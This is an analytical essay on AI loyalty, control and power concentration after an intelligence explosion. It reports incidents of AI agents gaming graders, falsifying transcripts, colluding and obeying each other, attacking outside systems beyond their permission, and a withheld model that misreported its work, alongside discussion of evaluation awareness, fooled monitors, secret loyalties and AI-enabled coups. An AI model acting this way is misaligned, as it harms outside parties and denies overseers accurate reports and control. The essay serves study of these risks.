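Finnveden and colleagues suspect that AI systems could eventually be more reliable than human staff, though they accept that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling humans. A human general always has some desires of his own, such as staying alive or gaining status, but designers might be able to build an AI general that cares much more single-mindedly about its assigned goal. The designers could also test it in many simulated crises, including ones meant to tempt it into disloyalty, and perhaps read its thoughts.

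An AI can be loyal in this sense and still make mistakes, as long as it never fails on purpose. Finnveden and colleagues argue that honest mistakes are very unlikely to cause the collapse of an institution that has backups of everything it needs. Such an institution only has to rule out deliberate betrayal.

An easier version of alignment, with human-level systems and plenty of time for checks, also allows for small differences in values. For example, an AI system that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction could disagree with its developers about whether a few borderline chemicals should be banned and still stop every serious weapons programme.

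Handing power to an AI that imperfectly shares the founders' values might even preserve those values better than handing it to future generations. Suppose the AI shares 90% of the founders' values and never has to hand over power again, while each human generation keeps 99% of the previous generation's values. After 11 generations, people would share slightly less than 90% of the founders' values, and after 100 generations only 37%.

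Occasional disobedience by the AI would probably threaten a dictator more than a constitutional government. A constitution might survive even if the AI misapplied one clause in a hundred, while a dictator whose AI obeyed 99% of his orders might still fall if it disobeyed the order to put down a rebellion. The orders he most needs it to obey are also likely to be unusual, so its training may have covered them least well.

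### Checking before winning

A lab in a race has to trust its AI systems before it becomes dominant, because it needs them to write its code, protect its computers and design its weapons. A disloyal system could use that access to take over before the lab finished checking its loyalty. It could also sabotage the checks, or give its own goals to the next system it helps to build.

Suppose the leading lab starts with a 20% chance that its AI system is disloyal. Suppose also that each month of checks halves that chance, and that a rival has a 10% chance of overtaking the lab each month.

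| Months of checks | Chance the AI is disloyal | Chance the lab still leads | Chance the lab leads with loyal AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 5% | 81% | 77% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 53% | 53% |
| 12 | 0.005% | 28% | 28% |

In this invented example, the lab has the best chance of winning with loyal AI if it stops after one month, even though there is still a one in ten chance that the AI is disloyal. An institution with no rivals could continue for a year and reduce that chance to one in 20,000. A careful lab with rivals might therefore rationally act before it was confident that its AI was loyal.

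Haste could also make the lab's decisions worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical Cuban missile crisis that runs ten times as fast and lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he believed he and his colleagues would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide in 24 hours.

Companies sometimes give up time for safety. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it improved its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed. A shared slowdown would give the leader time for checks without letting rivals overtake it. But rivals would have little reason to agree if they thought the leader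 would use that time to prepare to rule them.

### Testing what the system does

The most obvious way to test an AI's loyalty is to give it many orders and temptations and watch what it does. If it behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, its developer can be about 95% confident that it would fail less than once in 1,000 times in similar situations. A million robots run by that system, each facing one such situation a day, could still fail up to 1,000 times a day.

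Tests are weaker evidence of loyalty if the system can tell when it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is disloyal, and that a disloyal system has a 95% chance of recognising each test, behaves well if it does and misbehaves if it doesn't. If its chances of recognising each test are independent, passing 100 tests lowers the chance that the system is disloyal from 10% to about 0.07%. But if a disloyal system recognises every test by the same clue, the chance is still 10% after a million tests.

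Developers can't safely give an AI real power over the world to find out whether it would give that power back, because they might be unable to stop it if it failed the test. They can simulate a takeover instead, but a capable AI may notice that the weapons aren't real. This clue that it is being tested is very hard to remove.

Current models often suspect they are being tested. In its system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded, which the model doesn't always put into words. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scores better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also voices awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The better scores could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

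Confusion between tests and reality can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One of them, Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

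Tests before the models' release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. It later built a simulated version, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true, so their rate in a real incident might be quite different.

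These models weren't trying to seize power. Anthropic found that each one stuck to its assigned exercise, worked alone and didn't try to hide what it had done. Even systems like these could cause trouble for a ruler. If he ordered them to win a war game and somebody connected them to real missiles by mistake, they could launch the missiles while following his order.

### Reading its reasoning and comparing copies

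Developers can also look for disloyal motives in a system's chain of thought, the text it writes as it works through a problem. Anthropic initially concluded from this text that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company says it should have been more careful about inferring a model's actual beliefs from its stated ones.

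An AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic found that its new monitors for sabotage and reckless behaviour would have caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Interpretability methods examine a system's internal activity, aiming to avoid reliance on its own account. Anthropic reports in its system card that such analyses indicate Mythos 5 knows some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them, but they don't explain why it continues. In the real incident, Anthropic found only weak evidence that the model's statements sometimes conflicted with its internal state or overstated its confidence. These methods are still far from a test that could certify an AI's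 loyalty.

Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the context. The copies were much more likely than the original to see this evidence as a sign that the system was real. Since copies without the original's history could read the same evidence better, the original's conclusion was probably biased.

A developer can also use copies to check whether a model behaved well by luck. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same record, it continued the attack in most reruns. The original run alone would have made the model look much safer than it was. A developer could use the same method to estimate how often an AI general would obey an order, but only in situations it can reproduce convincingly.

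Anthropic changed the evidence between reruns to see what the behaviour depended on. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 was more likely to mention possible harm when it had stronger hints that its environment was real, but its actions didn't meaningfully change. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. By this measure, Opus 4.7 was more responsive to its instructions, even though it had knowingly attacked a real company.

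### The Hugging Face incident

Checks that compare copies of an AI work best if the copies can't cooperate. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a difficult cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents were supposed to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

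The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Many agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they expected an automated grader to reject it, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. They were wrong about the grader, and the attack did not improve their scores.

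The agents also sometimes obeyed each other, which is more worrying for a ruler. One agent stopped because nobody had authorised it to harm outside systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI concluded that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals they got from other agents. METR found that one agent coordinated much of the cheating, and estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. In a state run by AI, an agent like this could command part of the army even though no human had appointed it.

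The agents also tampered with the evidence supervisors would need. METR found deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the falsifications it saw were small. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were usually trying to fool the automated grader. But a developer that relies on transcripts to check loyalty needs them to be accurate, whatever the reason for the tampering.

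Copies of a system can therefore encourage each other's bad behaviour as well as correct each other's mistakes. Of the agents that joined the message board, 58% took part in the attack, enough to win a majority vote. But they were a small share of all the agents OpenAI launched, and most had tasks that may have been impossible. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a study published by Anthropic, also found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

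Better precautions would probably have made a large difference. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But people also had to notice problems and respond to them. One OpenAI team had seen some of the unauthorised communication in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant it was.

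METR's investigation had its own limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report mentions every important omission it knows of. The three researchers also spent just six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable. If a lab had a few weeks to decide whether its AI could safely take over an army, its investigators would face the same problem with much more material.

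The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. This evidence shows that large groups of today's agents can pursue an unintended aim for days while their developer thinks they are doing something else. It doesn't show that an AI system would try to overthrow its developer.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

Tests sometimes find problems before a model is released. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times didn't accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

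The model described in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and stopping it from being lazy when a task gets hard. A lab trying to become dominant would want the most persistent model it could get, because taking over the world would involve many hard tasks. That lab would also be in the most danger if the model went beyond its permitted scope.

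A company can also cancel a model's public release and still use the model internally. As Mint points out, many of the known incidents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never meant to release. A developer trying to seize power would probably use internal models too. OpenAI has responded to this problem in its rules for GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1. It now monitors the full record of what the model does and thinks, and requires an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

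### AI that repairs AI

A lab could save time if AI systems did the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on ten known problems, including deception, power seeking and excessive agreement with users. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt, and learned from each other's results. The copies worked for up to 48 hours, stopping earlier if they were no longer improving.

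The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Anthropic reports a score of 85% for the automated researchers' work on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time, a method that scored 85% would raise this to 94%, while one that scored 20% would raise it only to 68%.

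For all ten problems, the best methods also improved behaviour on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The small models had roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, and the improvements held in models up to 4.7 times larger. In another experiment, automated researchers reduced all ten problems at once in models with 32 and 72 billion weights. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers.

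The comparison with humans wasn't entirely fair. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to propose methods but no chance to revise them after seeing results, whereas they picked the best of about 150 automated methods. They therefore treat the result as evidence that AI can supply many promising ideas for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

A failure is also easier to repair when there is a good test for it. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks can measure success. They cite a warning that automated researchers may be dangerous when only fallible human judgement can tell whether their work is correct. Loyalty during a takeover is much closer to that case. A lab can count how often a model lies about a fact it knows, but it has no past takeovers to use in testing whether a superintelligence gives power back.

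Even on the measurable problems, the automated researchers' improvements didn't generalise when they optimised for only one benchmark. A developer that trained its AI to pass one simulated coup might similarly get a system that behaves well only in that simulation.

If the AI doing the repairs is disloyal, it might hide a flaw in the system it repairs. Chen and colleagues had another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code for each method and reject shortcuts. This could catch many ordinary forms of cheating, but it might miss a flaw that both copies share. A lab could instead check the code with an older, weaker model that it trusts more, but that model might not understand everything the stronger one does.

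### Rules against helping a developer seize power

Making an AI perfectly reliable would not help a developer rule if the AI reliably refused to take part. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that tells them not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether the process for gaining it is fair, whether anyone can hold the people with power accountable, and whether they act openly.

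Having Claude refuse unlawful orders is an attempt to restore the check on rulers that is lost when AI replaces soldiers. If a president replaced a million soldiers with a million copies of Claude, and every copy refused an unlawful order to carry out a coup, the coup would fail just as it would if the soldiers refused. It might fail more reliably, because he couldn't bribe some copies or threaten their families. But an argument that persuaded one copy that the coup was legitimate would probably persuade the rest.

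The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company's models should behave, also set limits, ruling out uses such as mass surveillance and undermining participation in civic processes. It placed OpenAI's top-level rules above instructions from the businesses and individuals who use the models, so a customer couldn't remove those limits simply by asking.

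OpenAI could remove them, because it writes the top-level rules. Anthropic can also change its constitution, and it says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A published rule helps outsiders notice a change of policy, but only if they can tell which rules the developer used to train the models it runs internally. A company planning a coup could leave the public document unchanged and train a separate model without the rule.

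Such retraining might not need much data. In the earlier experiment on flawed code, 6,000 training examples were enough to change GPT-4o's behaviour on subjects unrelated to code. Removing one deeply trained refusal without damaging a model's abilities could be harder, but a developer has the weights and the computers, and can try as many times as it wants.

The rules could still stop people who don't control the training process. An executive who asked the company's standard model to plan a coup would get a refusal, and would then need engineers to build a different model. Each engineer could refuse or warn someone. This protection is strongest while training a frontier model takes a large staff, and weakens as AI systems take over that work.

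If AI systems do most of a lab's work, their refusal to help might matter more than the human staff's. Suppose a lab has automated nearly all its research, and its founder asks the existing models to train a successor that will obey her without limits. If the models follow the rule against helping with illegitimate power, they should refuse. She could use older models or a competitor's open model, or hire people instead, but any of these would slow her down in a race.

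Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse to take part in something seriously wrong, but not to use deception or sabotage to prevent its own retraining or shutdown. A founder whose models refused to help with a coup could therefore still retrain them if she had enough other help. Models that resisted retraining would be a stronger barrier to a coup, but they might also resist an honest engineer trying to fix a dangerous mistake in their values.

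## Who inside the winning lab or state would command it

Even if a lab builds a superintelligence that faithfully obeys "the developer", somebody must settle who that is, and making the AI more loyal won't help until they do. Suppose the chief executive orders it to attack a rival's data centres. The board dismissed him an hour ago, but he says the vote doesn't count because one director never heard about the meeting. Meanwhile, the head of security has locked everyone out of the control room, and the president has sent the army to take over the building.

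A state that wins the race has the same problem, with ministers, generals and legislators in place of directors and engineers. If they fight over control for long enough, the state may lose its lead before anyone has used it, but if one of them wins quickly, the fight may only determine who rules.

### What each claimant could do

Each of these people can influence what the lab does, but some of their methods would no longer work if AI did the lab's work.

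| Claimant | Main source of power today | Once AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Gives orders and decides who has access | Stronger if the AI obeys him, because no staff can refuse |
| Board | Can dismiss the chief executive | Works only if the AI accepts the vote |
| Investors | Can withhold money and computers | Weaker once the lab earns enough, but an investor that owns the data centre can still switch it off |
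| Researchers with access to the weights | Can quit, leak the weights or tamper with training | Quitting matters little, but tampering matters more until AI runs the training too |
| Security staff | Control the keys, logs and doors | Lasts until AI guards replace them |
| Head of government | Commands police and can use contracts and emergency laws | Lasts while the state's forces are stronger than the lab's |
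| Military | Can seize buildings and arrest people | Lost if its weapons run on AI that obeys someone else |
| Legislature | Passes laws and budgets and holds inquiries | Works only if whoever commands the AI still obeys the law |

Automation mainly weakens people whose power comes from being able to refuse to work. If 200 researchers quit a lab that has a seven-week lead, the lab could easily lose the race, but their quitting wouldn't slow it down once AI had taken over their jobs. Researchers who want a say in how the lab uses superintelligence therefore have to demand one while the lab still needs them, which may be before they realize they need one.

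Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, expects struggles like this inside AI organisations. She told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that companies might lay off most of their staff and replace them with AI systems intensely loyal to a few people at the top. Some factions might also defeat others. In her more extreme scenarios, only a handful of people make the political decisions that matter, though elections may continue.

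A takeover could also be very fast. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence uses it to subvert every other political or military authority. That person might be an engineer who has hidden a back door in the system and whom no one had considered a likely dictator.

### How AI could help someone stage a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Hadshar and two Forethought colleagues, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors: AI that is loyal only to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

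A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him, leaving nobody to refuse his orders. An AI system with a secret loyalty is disposed to advance someone's interests without its other users knowing. For example, a lab could supply the army with robots that pass every security test and then obey the lab's chief executive on the day of the coup. Exclusive access might mean that only three people can use a lab's best model. They could ask it for weapons designs, cyberattacks or political strategies that nobody else could match, without anyone else knowing.

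The easiest path to power depends on who is trying. A head of government already has an army, so he mainly needs its robots to obey him even when his orders are illegal. He could also dismantle courts and elections gradually, using AI to find legal loopholes and write propaganda. The head of a lab has no army, so she would have to take over the state's systems by hacking them or building secret loyalties into them, or build enough military robots of her own, which would be slow and hard to hide.

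Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a secret loyalty in a model and found that outside testing mostly missed it, while inspecting the training data did better. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list insiders, foreign states and terrorist groups among those who might tamper with a model, and consider the available defences significantly underdeveloped. They think current models lack the awareness and independence to scheme for someone across many different situations, but may gain these abilities soon.

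Suspicion of a secret loyalty can cause trouble even if none exists. If the board suspects that the chief executive has planted one in the AI, it may try to remove him before he can use it. He may then have to choose between losing his job and trying to seize control of the AI, even if he had never planned a coup.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers write and enforce rules against using their systems for coups, check the systems for secret loyalties, and share access to the best models among several groups. They also want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading labs more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would limit the damage from a secret loyalty, just as dividing a robot army among different systems limits the damage from a cyberattack.

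These measures can move power as well as limit it. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight might prevent a coup by a lab but make it easier for officials to abuse their position. A well-meaning company might also secretly keep a switch to disable its systems in case the government tried to use them in a coup. Audits for secret loyalties would remove that safeguard too. Banning such a switch would protect the public only if something else restrained the government.

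Sharing access to the system would probably do more to prevent one person from taking control than a written policy would, because a chief executive can change the policy. But the sharing has to happen early, because once one group has a much better system than everyone else, that group decides whether to share it.

A plotter also can't ask many people to check the AI without revealing the plot, so a misaligned system might seize power for itself and leave no human faction in charge.

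### Why a ruler's allies might act first

Historically, insiders have overthrown dictators more often than popular uprisings have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose manner of exit he could establish, insiders removed 205, or 68%, while popular uprisings removed 32 and foreign intervention removed 16. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and 20 were assassinated. These figures exclude leaders who died naturally or lost power through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession.

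Svolik explains this through the problem of sharing power. A dictator promises his allies a share of the benefits of ruling, but no independent authority can make him keep the promise, because an authority strong enough to do that would be a check on the dictatorship. The allies can only threaten to replace him.

Today, courts enforce the contracts between a lab's partners. If a chief executive takes a co-founder's shares, the co-founder can sue, and the police will eventually enforce the judgment. But a lab that can defeat every government can also ignore the courts, so those contracts would become worthless once it won, unless the partners had found another way to enforce them.

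*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) models the balance of power between a ruler and his potential allies. The ruler controls a share λ of all power, his potential allies control the rest, and a government needs a share κ to survive. If λ is greater than κ, the ruler can govern alone. If λ is less than 1 − κ, his potential allies can govern without him.

Suppose a government needs 60% of all power, and a chief executive starts with 20% while his partners hold the rest. As AI takes over work that his partners used to control, his share rises by five percentage points a month. For the first four months, his partners could form a government without him. After that, they couldn't replace him even if they all joined together, although he would still need some of them until the eighth month, when he could govern alone. His partners would therefore lose the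 power to replace him four months before he stopped needing them.

Allies also have to consider whether the others will rebel, because a rebellion that too few join will fail. In Boix and Svolik's model, an ally who supports the ruler gets a benefit *b* if the ruler survives and nothing if the ruler falls. An ally who rebels gets θ from the challenger, but loses *r* as punishment if the rebellion fails. The rebellion succeeds if more than a share ρ\* of the allies join.

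Each ally has slightly different information about the challenger's offer. If an ally is exactly undecided, the model implies that she thinks the chance of failure is ρ\*. Supporting the ruler is then worth ρ\**b* to her, and rebelling is worth θ − ρ\**r*. She rebels if

θ > ρ\*(*b* + *r*)

Suppose each ally gets $1 million a year, the punishment for a failed rebellion is equivalent to losing $3 million, and half the allies have to join for a rebellion to succeed. A challenger must offer more than $2 million. If AI guards make a rebellion harder, so that 90% have to join, the challenger must offer more than $3.6 million. Even if the ruler then pays his allies nothing, the challenger must offer more than $2.7 million. With AI guards, the ruler can therefore break his promise to pay his allies and still be safer than he was when he paid them but had no such guards.

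Dictators can sometimes increase their power in this way without AI. A ruler takes a little power from his allies, who let it pass because they aren't sure that a rebellion would succeed. After several such steps, they may be too weak to resist. Svolik calls the result an established autocracy, as opposed to a contested one, in which allies can still threaten the ruler. Stalin, for example, began as the first among equals and ended with unlimited power over every Soviet official. Svolik thinks this should be rare, because allies often stop it, but that it can happen in any kind of dictatorship.

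Regular meetings and formal rules make sharing power easier. Allies who can't see what the ruler is doing may rebel because they wrongly suspect him of cheating. A weekly council gives them more information, and they will notice if he stops holding it. Boix and Svolik find that dictators who share power through such institutions tend to last longer. But the institutions work only while the allies could credibly rebel, and rulers abandon them when the balance of power shifts far enough in the ruler's favour.

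Shared dangers may also help sustain power sharing. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded in rebellion are usually very durable because rebel leaders had to delegate control to their commanders to win battles. The long history between leaders and commanders makes later promises to share power more believable. A lab's founders may also have a long history together, but if AI does the fighting, their leader doesn't have to give anyone else control of an army.

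AI could also free a dictator from having to choose between loyalty and competence. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) discusses how dictators often appoint loyal people to jobs that require competence. A brilliant general might win more wars, but he might also overthrow the ruler. If a ruler could make AI systems both brilliant and loyal, he would no longer have to put up with incompetent generals, and his human allies would have one less reason to feel safe.

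### Five equal partners

Suppose five partners control the winning lab. Each has one vote and expects 20% of whatever the lab controls. The AI obeys any four of them, so four could order it to lock out the fifth and raise their own shares to 25%. If the AI then obeyed any three of the remaining four, and later any two of the remaining three, the exclusions could continue until only two partners were left, since neither could outvote the other.

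If each partner is equally likely to be the next to go, these are the prospects at each stage:

| Partners left | Share of each | A given partner's chance of still being there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 80% |
| 3 | 33% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% |

On average, nobody gains anything, because a 40% chance of getting half is worth the same as a certain 20%. Most people would prefer the certain 20%, since the gamble carries a 60% chance of losing everything. But suppose three partners invite a fourth to join them against the fifth. If she accepts, her share rises to 25%. If she refuses, they may make the same offer to the fifth and exclude her. So she could join a plot she dislikes because she doesn't trust the others to refuse.

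Even if the other four partners think ahead, they might still exclude the fifth. Once four are left, each might prefer a guaranteed quarter to a 50% chance of half, so they might all agree to exclude no one else. That would make excluding the fifth partner safer for them and more tempting. The fifth is better protected if the others fear that they won't be able to stop excluding one another.

Requiring four of the five keys for every order prevents any one partner from seizing the AI, but it doesn't stop four partners from excluding the fifth. Requiring all five keys would stop them, but it would also let any partner block any order. If each partner has an independent 2% chance of being unavailable or refusing in an emergency, the five-key rule fails in 9.6% of emergencies and the four-key rule in 0.4%. The partners could require four keys for ordinary orders and five for any change to the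 list of keyholders. They would then have to define ordinary orders carefully, because four partners might otherwise order the police robots to arrest the fifth.

Keys also can't stop one partner from acting without the other four if that partner can copy the weights to another data centre or retrain the AI to ignore the keys. Each partner would want to inspect the system independently, and all five might have to rely on other AI systems to do it.

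An AI-enforced agreement might work better, because it could provide the independent authority that dictatorships lack. The five could give an AI system the goal of protecting their equal shares and tell it to ignore any later order to exclude someone. Hadshar says AI might be able to enforce deals permanently, though it isn't clear that this will be technically possible. If it were, the partners would no longer need to threaten each other, and the one gradually becoming stronger couldn't use that strength.

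But the enforcer would have to be stronger than any four of the partners, so they would have to give up command of their most powerful system to make the agreement safe. They would also have to agree on the enforcer before one of them gained control, and check that its builders hadn't made it secretly loyal to anyone. A partner who expected to win the struggle would have good reason to delay the negotiations.

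### OpenAI's struggles over control

OpenAI's founders argued over who would control AGI in 2017, when they were discussing creating a for-profit company to raise more money. Elon Musk proposed that he would control the company at first, and wrote that this would change quickly as the board grew. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that the proposed structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI, and that the founders had started OpenAI partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship. In the same email, they questioned why Sam Altman wanted so much to be chief executive.

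Sutskever and Brockman could have believed Musk was sincere and still worried, because a person can sincerely promise to give up control in three years and later change his mind. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in February 2018. The emails became public through his later dispute with OpenAI, and both sides had reasons to choose passages that helped them. Still, the emails show that the founders disagreed about who should have final control.

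On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with the directors. The board had the legal right to do this, and the company's investors had no vote. But Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, was among them. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back under a mostly new board.

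The employees won because OpenAI couldn't function without them. If it had already automated its research, their threat to leave would have given them little leverage, and the result would have depended on whom the AI obeyed. If it obeyed the board, Altman would probably have stayed out. If it obeyed Altman personally, the board's vote would have achieved nothing. If it obeyed whoever was chief executive, it would have had to switch from Altman to Mira Murati, then to Emmett Shear, and then back to Altman in less than a week.

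The courts have been much slower. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in February 2024, accusing them of abandoning the company's charitable mission. He withdrew the case that June and filed another in August. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted control for himself and was now trying to harm a competitor. In January 2026, almost two years after the first lawsuit, a federal judge decided that a jury should hear the case. A process this slow might settle who owns a company, but it would be too late to stop someone who needed only a few weeks to seize power.

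State officials still had considerable influence while the litigation continued. OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it completed a restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board and got about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft got about 27%. No single shareholder can outvote all the others under this arrangement, but it doesn't settle who could give orders to a superintelligence in an emergency.

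### Governments and labs

A government can also try to dictate how a lab's AI behaves without taking over the lab. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in March.

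Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The dispute therefore involved several of the claimants: a chief executive, a president, the military and a court. It also showed how competition weakens a lab's position, as OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. If only one lab had superintelligence, the government couldn't turn to another supplier, but it would have a much stronger reason to seize the lab.

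Relations were friendlier by September 2026, when Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to set up internal controls and that someone chosen by Trump would oversee the accord. It also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These checks could make it harder for a chief executive to use AI secretly. But the accord is voluntary, and it doesn't settle whether a lab or the president would command a superintelligence if they disagreed.

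An outside auditor would help most if it reported to several bodies. If it reported only to the chief executive, the chief executive could ignore a warning about himself, and if it reported only to the president, the president might learn how to take over the lab before the legislature knew the lab had anything worth seizing. Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that courts and legislators could keep up with the people they are supposed to check.

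### How the struggle could end

One person might win the struggle for command. He would have to remove everyone who could still replace him and make sure the AI obeyed him personally, not just whoever held his office. If he managed that, the struggle would only have decided who got the chance to rule permanently. The struggle might even help him, because each failed plot would give him a reason to remove more rivals. Unless he could avoid dying, he would still have to settle who succeeded him.

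A committee is less likely to last if each member's safety depends on being able to threaten the others. One member might find a better weapon or persuade a majority to exclude the rest. If such a committee had a 0.5% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 39% chance of doing so within a century. A breakdown wouldn't necessarily free anyone outside the committee, because the member who won could inherit all its power and become a permanent ruler.

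The members might avoid this by agreeing on a constitution and letting AI enforce it. People who trust each other have less need for such an arrangement, so conflict among the members could make permanence more likely. Five rivals who each fear a dictatorship by one of the others might all accept fixed rules that none of them would have chosen alone. Those rules might then determine the future, though none of the rivals would control it personally.

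If the state took over the lab, it would still be unclear who within the state would command the AI. A president might defeat the lab's chief executive and then have to deal with generals, courts and a legislature. In a working democracy, voters could later replace him, so the government would command the AI while its leaders kept changing. If he used the AI to cancel elections, he would become a dictator, as the chief executive might have without the takeover.

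Open conflict inside the winning lab or state could keep it from gaining permanent control. Suppose two factions each copy the weights and take half the lab's computers. Each faction then has an AI loyal to it and good reason to sabotage the other. If they fight for two months, a rival that was seven weeks behind could overtake both. The factions might also damage the world so badly that nobody could dominate it for decades. But if one faction won in two days, it would keep most of the lead and have fewer partners to worry about.

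## Ageing, death and succession of the rulers

A ruler who wins the struggle for command still has to plan for his own death. If he chooses an heir, that heir has a claim to power and can become a rival while the ruler is still alive. Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president of Kazakhstan in March 2019, after 29 years in charge, and handed the office to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, an ally he had chosen. Nazarbayev kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. When protests spread in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that job and had powerful people linked to him arrested, including the head of intelligence.

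The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz (2022) write in *After Putin* that most autocrats refuse to name an heir because they fear this kind of outcome. Naming an heir can also anger the others who wanted the job. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing to install his wife, Grace, as his successor.

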